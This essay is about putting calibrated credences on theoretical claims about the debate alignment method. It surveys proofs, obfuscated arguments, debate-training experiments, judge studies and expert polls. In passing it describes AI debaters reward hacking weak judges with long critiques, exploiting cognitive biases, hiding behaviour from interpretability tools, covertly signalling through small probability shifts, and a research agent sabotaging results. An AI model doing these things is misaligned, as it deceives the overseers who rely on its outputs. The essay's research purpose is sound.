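# Putting calibrated credences on theoretical claims about alignment methods

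## What a credence in a theoretical claim is

Philosophers and statisticians call a degree of belief a credence, and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, gives a credence of 70% to the claim "Debate breaks for advanced models." Debate is a proposed alignment method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge, a human in the original design, picks the winner. The 70% is how strongly she believes the claim, given the evidence and arguments she knows. She isn't reporting a failure rate, because nobody has yet trained and tested the advanced models she has in mind, and she doesn't mean that debate would give the wrong answer seven times in ten.

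A credence can be understood in terms of betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 would consider 70p a fair price, so she would buy the ticket at 60p and sell it at 80p. This is harder to apply to a sentence about debate, because somebody must eventually decide whether the ticket pays, and it is far from clear who would do that or when.

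One outcome also tells us very little about whether 70% was a good number. If the sentence turns out false, well, so do three in ten of the sentences that deserve 70%. Any test has to run over many claims. Say the researcher gives 70% to each of twenty claims and then learns the answers. If fourteen are true, her credences were calibrated, meaning that they matched the frequency of truth. If only ten are true, she looks overconfident, and a colleague might start to hear her "70%" as "about even". (Only looks, because with twenty independent claims luck alone typically moves the count by about two in either direction.)

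### The debate method

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while working at OpenAI. They wanted a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly, a problem that researchers now call scalable oversight. The basic game has five steps, here with the paper's own holiday example:

1. Both debaters see a question, such as where the judge should go on vacation.
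2. Each debater states an answer. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction along the lines of "pick the one who said the most useful true thing".
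5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

During training, the system plays this game against itself many times, much as Go programs do. Because human time is scarce, another model can learn to predict the human's verdicts and judge most of the games. After training, users can stop after the second step and take the answer. If all has gone well, the debater should open with an answer that would survive cross-examination, because it has learned which answers do.

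That answer should be honest if, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the whole method rests on this claim. The case for a false answer must contain at least one false step, and the opponent needs to find only one and steer the argument towards it. The judge can then follow the argument down to a point small enough to check, without having to take in the full case for either side.

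Counting primes is a clear example of the mechanism. Alice states how many primes there are below a number so large that nobody could count them all. She must also say how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and so on until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge checks. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, this takes about a hundred rounds. Alice's best strategy is to give the right total, since Bob then has no winning reply.

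Irving and colleagues generalised this with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only make quick checks, with a single adviser, can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once someone supplies them (a completed sudoku, for instance). With two perfect debaters, the same judge reaches the right verdict on every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be much larger. PSPACE includes the problem of determining who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

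That is a real theorem, but it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, and the paper calls its complexity arguments only analogies. Irving acknowledged these limits in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), where he imagined a debater who insists that there are no black swans. If exactly one exists, a strong enough opponent finds it and wins, but a weaker one does not, and the false claim stands. He also worried that a skilled debater could exploit human judges' biases. Seven years later, he told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on AI risk, that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

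### How a theoretical claim differs from an ordinary forecast

A theoretical claim, such as "Debate breaks for advanced models", is about how a method behaves in principle or in systems that nobody has built yet, and it rests mainly on argument. It helps to compare such a claim with an ordinary forecast, which people often put a percentage on.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 330 AI experts and others, plus 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he made his forecasts, and much of the work was reading the question's rules. "Solved" meant that the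 Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, had accepted the solution, and it waits at least two years after publication to do so. Mayland could put 2027 at 2% almost entirely for that reason. "Substantially help" was vaguer, and the question's writers tied it to the verdict of five expert mathematicians. For 2030 he said 40%, while the experts' median was 20.4%. That is a big disagreement, but both sides were answering nearly the same question, and we will eventually be able to tell who was closer.

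Unlike the prize question, the claim about debate mixes logic with empirical matters. The mathematical part is whether some set of rules makes honesty the best strategy for debaters with limited computing power. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, called it unclear whether debate would work for such debaters. Theorists are still working on this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with guarantees for one class of sufficiently stable problems, while *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the subject.

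The rest is an empirical question about people and machines. The 2018 paper included one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding in its title. That finding is a problem for any plan to save human time by giving most of the judging to a weaker model. A single credence in "debate breaks" has to combine judgments about the state of the proofs, the quality of the judges, and whether training finds the honest strategy even where one exists. Two people could both say 70% for different reasons, one because they doubt the mathematics and the other because they doubt human judges.

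The claim's wording is also ambiguous. "Advanced" could mean somewhat better than today's models or far beyond any human. "Breaks" could mean an occasional wrong answer, or that lying becomes the winning strategy. In July 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, by the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), presented readers of the Effective Altruism Forum with fifteen statements about alignment, many of them about as loosely worded as this one. The instructions told voters to treat their percentage of agreement as their credence. One reader replied that he could not, because his answers might range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions.

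The results partly support him. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 84% of voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal workings. That figure reveals little about anyone's credence, because it would be the same whether every voter who agreed was 55% or 95% confident. A separate panel of 14 researchers, most of whom focus on risks of extreme suffering, was split, and one of them remarked that the answer would depend a lot on specifics. CaML concluded that people had read several terms differently. Mayland describes the result of a badly defined question as "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

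The claim about debate may also never be settled. It has no resolution date, and no body like the Clay Institute is responsible for judging it. Developers might never train a very advanced model through debate, so the claim might never be tested. If they do, they will be using the method on answers that people cannot check, so a failure could easily go unnoticed. Present-day experiments provide only limited evidence. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays, whereas human debaters can keep going for hours, and he took this as a sign that the experiments are not yet in the regime that matters. A proof could settle some narrower, mathematical version of the claim. If the broad version came true in the most conspicuous way, with a misaligned system seizing control, probably nobody would score the forecasts.

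### What the numbers are for

Giving a number is still worthwhile despite these difficulties, mostly because people already act as though they had one when they decide which research to fund. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a post that accompanied the paper of the same name, the UK AI Security Institute based a research agenda on the gaps in the case for debate and said that it aimed to scale up such work dramatically. Irving has since co-founded a research organisation, Resolution, that spreads its money over several approaches, from learning theory to philosophy, on the grounds that nobody knows which will succeed. When 80,000 Hours asked him which technique he would bet on, he named a combination of three and gave no probability for any of them. But he also said that one would have to be really confident in a single area to stop hedging across the others, and "really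 confident" expresses a credence without giving a number. A budget that gives one approach twice as much money as another depends on such a judgement, even if nobody writes it down.

The other decision is whether to *rely* on debate. A developer who has trained a powerful system this way must choose whether to deploy it, and Buhl and colleagues sketch the safety case that the developer would need. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, say by producing false results. The developer would have to show that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game implies being mostly honest, that this honesty lasts through deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did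 not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind.

Funding and deployment decisions need precision at different ends of the scale. Suppose one person gives "debate breaks" 70% and another gives it 95%. Both would say in conversation that it probably breaks, and neither should stake anything important on debate alone. For a funder, though, the first person leaves a 30% chance that the method holds up and the second leaves 5%, a sixfold difference in how promising the research looks. For a developer, moving from a 5% chance of failure to 1% might decide whether to deploy. A credence good enough for awarding grants may be far from good enough for trusting a system, and most of the credences people now offer about alignment methods could probably, at best, inform a grant.

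Other fields have had to put numbers on uncertain expert opinion for decades, and three bodies of evidence from that work bear on credences about alignment. The first is from structured expert elicitation, in which risk analysts use fixed procedures to obtain, check and combine experts' probability judgements where data are scarce. The second is from calibration scoring, which compares the probabilities people stated with what happened, and so shows whose numbers deserve weight. The third is from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Its authors grade their findings on set scales of confidence and likelihood, and researchers have studied how readers understand the words in those scales.

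## Stating the claim precisely enough to be true or false

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, had to deal with vague claims long before AI debate existed. In the 1970s a group at the research institute SRI International interviewed experts and turned their judgements into probabilities. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) describes the group's methods, and its glossary includes a check called the "clairvoyance test", which many analysts now call the clarity test. Under this test, a question is ready for a probability only if a clairvoyant who knew every fact could give the value of the uncertain quantity as a single number, without asking for clarification.

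With a yes-or-no claim, the clairvoyant only has to answer "true" or "false". She couldn't do that for "Debate breaks for advanced models" without first asking what "advanced" and "breaks" mean, which of several proposed sets of rules the debaters follow, how capable the judge is, and whether the claim is about debaters trained to play this game or about perfect play.

A claim can pass the clairvoyant test even if nobody can ever settle it, because the clairvoyant knows things that no person will ever find out. For example, "In 2031, a model trained through debate will give its developer a false answer that nobody ever notices" is fairly clear, but no one could ever confirm it.

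Someone who says that debate breaks could mean at least four things:

- No set of rules makes honesty the winning strategy for debaters with limited computing power.
- Good rules exist, but training doesn't lead the debaters to the honest strategy.
- Judges' accuracy falls below some stated level as the debaters pull further ahead of them.
- Debate alone doesn't make a system safe, even if the debaters are honest and the verdicts are right.

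Quite different evidence bears on each of these.

### Whether the right rules exist

The 2018 proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob can refute a false total because he can work out which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Without that ability, he may be unable to refute it, a difficulty that the alignment researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

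*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with another question about primes. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked whether the product of two huge random primes is itself prime. A standard test quickly shows them both that it isn't, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the two factors. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides the range of possible factors into, say, ten intervals and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number. So he guesses an interval, Alice divides it into ten more, and he guesses again. He almost certainly ends up at an interval with no factor in it, and the judge checks it and finds that Alice was right about that interval. Alice doesn't know where the flaw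 is either, so she isn't hiding it. Arguments like this also turned up in Barnes's experiments, which suggests that the problem arises in practice as well as in theory.

A protocol from 2024 avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check. That gives up much of what made debate attractive, namely that the debaters could zoom in on one small part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to keep the zooming, and their prover-estimator debate changes Bob's job:

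1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, and at the bottom a human judgement decides. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's errors, but only when she has called their direction correctly.

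Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again one level down, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

This design works less well for delicate arguments. If a conclusion needs every one of 100 steps to be right, Bob can put a 1% chance of error on each step and maintain that exactly one of them is always wrong, so the conclusion fails. Alice will struggle to show that 1% is too high. The claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, is less delicate. To overturn it, Bob would have to put a 25% chance of a fatal flaw on every supportive study, and Alice could much more easily show that this is too high.

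Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this difference with a number, ρ (rho). If each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. For the drug ρ is 4, and for the chain of steps it is 100. Their theorem assumes that Alice can split up the problem in a way that has a low ρ, which they call stability, and that she can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up. An honest Alice then wins against any Bob. An honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even when her argument is unstable, and he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. Unstable arguments therefore lose whether or not they are true, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

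An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability, and three of the six authors later found and fixed it. So a reader who gave that version of the theorem 99% because it came with a proof would have been wrong. (The corrected theorem is also demanding. With ρ at 4 and five levels of subclaims, a guarantee that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly needs each assumption to hold on all but two or three questions in a million.)

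*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* improves on this protocol. Alice again splits up her claim, and Bob can either object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to pursue. Suppose she claims that 66 of 99 papers support her. If most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of those 66 are lies, and Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one at random. With three levels of subclaims, his chance of picking a lie at every level is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch her with 99% probability. An exhaustive search would cover about 970,000 small claims. If she claims only 50 of the 99, Bob points out that a single bad paper would reverse the majority, and she loses immediately.

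Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. The earlier guarantee held only on average, and it relied on Bob adapting to Alice's particular strategy. The paper also proves that a protocol can't do fundamentally better than this one on any given problem if it uses human judgement only as a black box, asking people questions and taking their answers.

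The clairvoyant's answer now depends on which problems the claim covers. One proof refutes the claim "No rules make honesty win, even on stable problems." Another shows that no black-box rules can expose lies with little computation on problems that split only into delicate arguments. It is still uncertain how many of the questions people would want to ask advanced models are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where people weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science or law. The claim "This code contains no backdoor" looks much less likely to be stable, since a single backdoor makes it false.

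The word "advanced" also matters. Irving explains in online comments that the two debaters need similar abilities, so that Bob knows what Alice knows. Two copies of one model should meet this requirement. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't defend against, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A winning strategy can exist without any training run finding it. The reward for honesty may also be small. In the example with ρ at 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/4,096, on a scale from −1 to 1. Developers could at least tell that training had failed if the payoff fell below the known threshold. According to the paper on the newer protocol, the protocol's stronger kind of equilibrium should also make training more stable, though the paper contains no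 training runs.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They gave competition-style mathematics problems to a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. In the ordinary set-up, one model wrote a solution and earned a reward when the judge accepted it. In the debate set-up, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

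Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and the last. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters a lot because a developer who lacks the right answers can't see when to stop training.

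In early runs, however, the critic could write as much as it liked, and it learned to win almost every time with long critiques because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think that without some such restriction, debate training would probably lead to hacking the judge by default. Since debate mostly worked with the word limit but failed without it, a usable version of the claim has to state how much the developer may adjust the setup first.

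Kenton and colleagues give a good example of such a version. They define reward hacking as a fall, over the course of training, in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers, which anyone with the data can check. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself and the debater peaked at about 75%, so the judge was only slightly weaker than the debater, and the experiment doesn't test whether the result extends to superhuman debaters. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, where accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

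### Whether judges keep up

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) introduces a measure of the fewest bits of a debate's transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict, and finds that this number can in principle be very small. For questions that depend on every part of the input, a lower bound on the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. But this theory assumes that the judge gets those few bits right.

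Real judges often choose the wrong answer even after a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* draws on 507 human judgements about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

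The human result is a clear improvement but not far above a coin toss. Debate passed if "breaks" means that accuracy falls below 55%, but failed if it means below 60%. Two people who never named a threshold could therefore use the same data to support opposite sides of an argument.

Debaters can also sway judges with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). They worked whether that side was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect, so their effect on accuracy depends on who uses them. The study kept only manipulated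 debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so a random sample of tricks might have had a smaller effect.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows, by pitting models of different strengths against each other. They measured general ability in Elo points, the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. From their fitted curves, they estimated that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the system was 400 points stronger than its overseer, and less often when the gap was larger. Debate did best of the four kinds of oversight they tried. On their main set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. These results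 are encouraging, but they come from early 2025 models answering short factual questions, and the set-up assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other rather than collude.

A bigger capability gap between critic and judge doesn't always make debate less effective. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped the judge in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. Those three included the pair with the widest gap, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at *recognising* a wrong answer, and whether the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate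 made no difference, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated the objection as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a law, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but anyone who forecasts the effect of "the capability gap" should state which capability they mean.

These experiments may also miss the problem that worries theorists most, obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can find. Irving thinks most follow-up studies since the original work on these arguments have been too underpowered to detect them. A good score on puzzles where a critic can refute a wrong answer in 100 words is weak evidence about such arguments.

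### Whether honest debate is enough for safety

Suppose the debaters are honest and the verdicts are correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an honest debater still chooses which true things to say, in what order, and how to frame them. It could use that freedom to pursue an aim of its own.

Holland and colleagues work through an example using the 2024 protocol, in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can shift each report slightly up or down within that tolerance to pass on information about something the judge was never asked to assess. Each shift is too small to change the verdict, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for persistent bias across rounds, which narrows this channel but gives the judge more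 work. The result is purely mathematical, and no one has observed a model doing this in a debate, but it shows that "the verdicts are right" and "the interaction is safe" are separate claims.

Irving treats debate as a shortcut through an enormous imaginary process of human reasoning, and he separates two related questions: whether that process would be safe, and whether training for debate gets us something close to it. If people are systematically biased about a subject, the process can go wrong regardless of how training goes. The safety case for debate described in the previous section also needs several conditions besides honesty in the game. Hardly anyone who works on debate would claim that it is sufficient by itself, so "debate breaks" is close to a truism if it means only that debate is not sufficient.

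### One person, four credences

The credences in this table are invented for an imaginary researcher who has read all this work. They show how far apart one person's answers can be.

| A more precise version of "debate breaks" | Invented credence |
|---|---|
| No rules make honesty the winning strategy for debaters with limited computing power, even on stable problems. | 2% |
| In the first published attempt to train a leading model through debate on open-ended research tasks, the judge's verdicts match the truth less well at the end than at the start. | 55% |
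| After a debate between the strongest models of 2028, non-experts choose the correct one of two answers less than 75% of the time. | 80% |
| A model can be honest in every debate and still do serious harm if its developer uses no other safeguard. | 98% |

Her reasons are easy to reconstruct. She leaves 2% in the top row because proofs sometimes contain mistakes. She is torn about training because the one good result depended on a word limit and a judge who was nearly as able as the debater. She doubts human judges because 57.6% is far below 75%. She regards the bottom row as nearly certain.

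If someone asks her for a single credence that debate breaks, she could give any answer from 2% to 98% without changing any of her beliefs. A colleague who answers 20% may agree with her on every row of the table. Averaging the four numbers wouldn't help, because the average isn't a credence in any particular claim.

Even these versions don't fully pass the clarity test. The clairvoyant would still have to ask what counts as open-ended research or serious harm, and what to say if nobody attempts the training run. But she would have far fewer questions, and most of the possible answers would probably move the researcher's credences by only a few points.

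### What happens when a poll skips the test

The 2026 polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) show how much people's answers can depend on wording that looks clear enough. A panel of 14 researchers first responded privately to 14 statements, on an 11-point scale from strong disagreement (−5) to strong agreement (+5). CaML then added clarifications that the panel had suggested, plus one more statement, and opened the polls to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers cast 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement, and left more than 100 comments.

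One statement was that deceptive AIs "will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". The community voters mostly agreed (84%), but the panel's average was almost neutral, at +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. If −5 stands for a credence of 0% and +5 for 100%, the panel's average is 54%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

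Experts may be less worried than the wider community, but the polls don't establish this because the claim can be read in several ways. A footnote defined deceptive AIs as ones that are trying to hide features of themselves, and the instructions set a default horizon of about two years. The clairvoyant would still have to ask whether one such AI is enough or most of them must succeed, and whether they have to beat today's tools or the best tools of 2028. "Will be able to hide" is also a weaker claim than "will hide", and CaML's own summary of the result switches from one to the other. One panellist wrote that hiding would be a problem only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave an AI a lot of influence over training, and not if they took reasonable precautions. That panellist could have a high credence in one version of the claim and a low credence in the other, and a vote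 near the middle would show neither.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to interpretability. The community saw clarifications that the panel had not. CaML also couldn't distinguish a voter who was undecided after careful thought from one who had no idea and clicked the middle.

The statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering produced the community's widest spread of answers, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Some of the division apparently arose because voters used different standards for neglect. Those who agreed tended to compare the attention the issue gets with the moral stakes, while those who disagreed tended to compare it with how much ordinary people care. Two such voters could accept all the same facts and still answer differently.

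The reader who objected that his answers might run from one end of the scale to the other gave the example of the statement that benchmarks will become useless. He asked whether this meant 90%, 99% or 99.9% of benchmarks, whether it meant current or future ones, and how useless they had to be. He recommended clarifying each question until a forecasting site such as Metaculus could publish it, and said he would otherwise put very little weight on the results. Another participant had to change an answer "quite a lot" after learning from a comment what the organisers had meant.

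More senior respondents have the same trouble. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees ahead of the event, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. In one question, the organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

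Their comments make that range harder to interpret. One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no humans like us around. Another took the word to mean both that humanity had lost control and that few or none of its values survived. A third put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their lives today. These respondents no doubt disagree about the risk too, but we can't tell from the numbers alone how much of the spread comes from that disagreement rather than from different uses of the word.

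The same survey asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, and this time the organisers defined the term as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Several respondents said that including physical work made their dates later, and one said their date would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. One advantage of giving a definition is that people can say how much their answers depend on it.

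### The case against too much precision

The most serious drawback of precise questions is that they can leave out what people cared about. The Millennium Prize question in the previous section was clear, but Mayland's 2% for 2027 mostly reflected the Clay Institute's waiting period, so readers learned little from it about how good AI would be at mathematics. The same could easily happen with debate. A forecast about whether non-experts will score below 75% in 2028 might depend on how the experimenters choose their questions, and be of little help in deciding whether to trust a debate-trained system with safety research.

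People may also decline to read a precise claim closely. In the discussion of the leaders' survey, someone asked an AI safety researcher for his answer to a carefully specified Metaculus question about the time from weak general AI to superintelligence. He declined because he didn't want to spend time understanding the exact conditions that would make an answer right or wrong, and he worried that his answer might depend on "finicky details". In the same comment he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, without defining takeover. His worry was reasonable, but a loosely worded claim also depends on details, which each reader fills in privately.

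CaML's organisers replied to their critic that clearer questions might be less accessible, and he had already granted that they would reduce participation. That may be a good reason to leave the questions imprecise in a poll meant to start a conversation. The written comments are then more valuable than the percentages, because they show what people thought they were answering.

One sensible compromise is to keep the loose claim and list several precise versions beside it, with different thresholds, so that the assessment doesn't depend on a single wording. Proxy questions, which can be settled soon and bear on a claim that can't, take this idea further. The decision to be made can then guide which version gets the most care. A funder considering paying for more theory mainly needs to know how many important questions are stable. A developer who wants to use debate on next year's model needs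 a claim about that model, its judge, and the rate of wrong verdicts that would be acceptable for the planned use.

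## Whether probabilities apply to logical and conceptual propositions

The imaginary researcher in the previous section gave a credence of 2% to the claim that no rules make honesty the winning strategy, even on stable problems. A published proof refutes that claim, but she kept the 2% in case the proof contains a mistake. Although this looks like ordinary caution, it violates the usual rules of probability, which require a credence of zero in any mathematical falsehood.

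Under the rules of probability, no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who follows the rules must therefore be as sure of the claim as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, they must give it a probability of 0. Either way, they can't give it 10%, the sensible probability for somebody who hasn't worked the digit out.

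The same problem arises for an unproved theorem about a debate protocol. Suppose a researcher gives 70% to the conjecture that some new protocol makes honesty win on a wider class of problems. Coherence requires a credence of 1 if the axioms of mathematics imply the conjecture and 0 if they imply its negation, so 70% is allowed only if the axioms leave the conjecture open. This standard assumes what philosophers call logical omniscience, because only a reasoner who already knew every consequence of her beliefs could meet it.

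The difficulty also arises outside pure mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer whose program we know but whose output we haven't had time to work out. A training run with fixed code, data and random numbers is a computation of this kind, so even "training finds the honest strategy" is partly a claim about what a known calculation would produce. Conceptual claims raise the same problem. A person can find out by thinking whether a model could be honest in every debate and still do harm, since one coherent example would show that it could.

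### Coherence for people who can't prove everything

The traditional argument for following the rules of probability, even though nobody can fully satisfy them, comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti and relies on bets like the £1 tickets described earlier. If a person's credences break the rules, a bookmaker can trade tickets with her so that she loses money whatever happens, an arrangement known as a Dutch book. For example, the researcher with the 2% thinks 98p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if good rules exist for stable problems. If the proof is correct, a bookmaker who buys one from her at that price makes 2p in every possible situation.

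But the bookmaker can plan this only if he knows that the proof is correct. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker needs one logical fact that the bettor lacks. A bookmaker who has already seen the end of a horse race can also take money from people with reasonable credences. The researcher loses because the bookmaker knows more mathematics than she does, and it's hard to see why that should make her irrational.

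The statistician I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950, and proposed a weaker standard of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. He later wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thought alone. For example, a chess player's estimate of her chances of winning changes when she looks another move ahead, although she learns nothing new about the position.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a person has to respect a logical fact only once she knows it. On this view, the researcher may keep her 2% while she merely thinks the proof is right. She may also give 70% to an unproved conjecture.

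Hacking's standard still rules out a lot. Suppose she gives 40% to the conjecture that a protocol works on all stable problems and 30% to the conjecture that it works on the especially stable ones, though she knows that the first implies the second. A bookmaker with no mathematical talent can sell her a ticket that pays £1 if the first is true for 40p, and buy the same kind of ticket on the second from her for 30p. If both conjectures are true, the payouts cancel. If only the second is true, he gains another £1. He makes at least 10p in every case, and she could have found the mistake herself without settling either conjecture.

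The weakness of Hacking's proposal is that it gives no guidance on what credences to start with. Someone who knows little logic could give almost any credence to an unproved theorem and still meet the proposal's requirements.

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman defined coherence for probabilities over all the sentences of a formal language, an ideal that a reasoner might approach with unlimited time. Forty years later he considered reasoners with limited capacity for deduction, and asked for coherence only within a restricted set of sentences and the inferences available among them. A credence then depends partly on which sentences the reasoner is considering, and it can change when she considers more sentences. Gaifman had also proposed that belief in a generalisation should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more of its instances, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that no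 computable method can do this and also be logically consistent in the limit.

Some philosophers prefer to keep logical omniscience and explain the apparent counterexamples differently. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, points out that "credence" is a theoretical term, so we never directly observe someone giving a necessary truth less than 100% credence. We observe people saying they don't know the 12th digit of π, or accusing a cashier of giving the wrong change when they have miscounted it themselves. This is a fair warning about the theory of mind, but it matters less to someone deciding how much time to spend on an unproved conjecture, because she needs a number to act on whether or not philosophers call it a credence.

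### A market in unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a standard that says more than Hacking's and that a real computer could meet. They imagine a slow process that proves theorems one after another, like a community of mathematicians who send machine-checked proofs to a database. Beside it sits a reasoner who tries to guess ahead of the proofs. The set-up works like a stock market:

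1. Each day, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. The price is her credence in the sentence.
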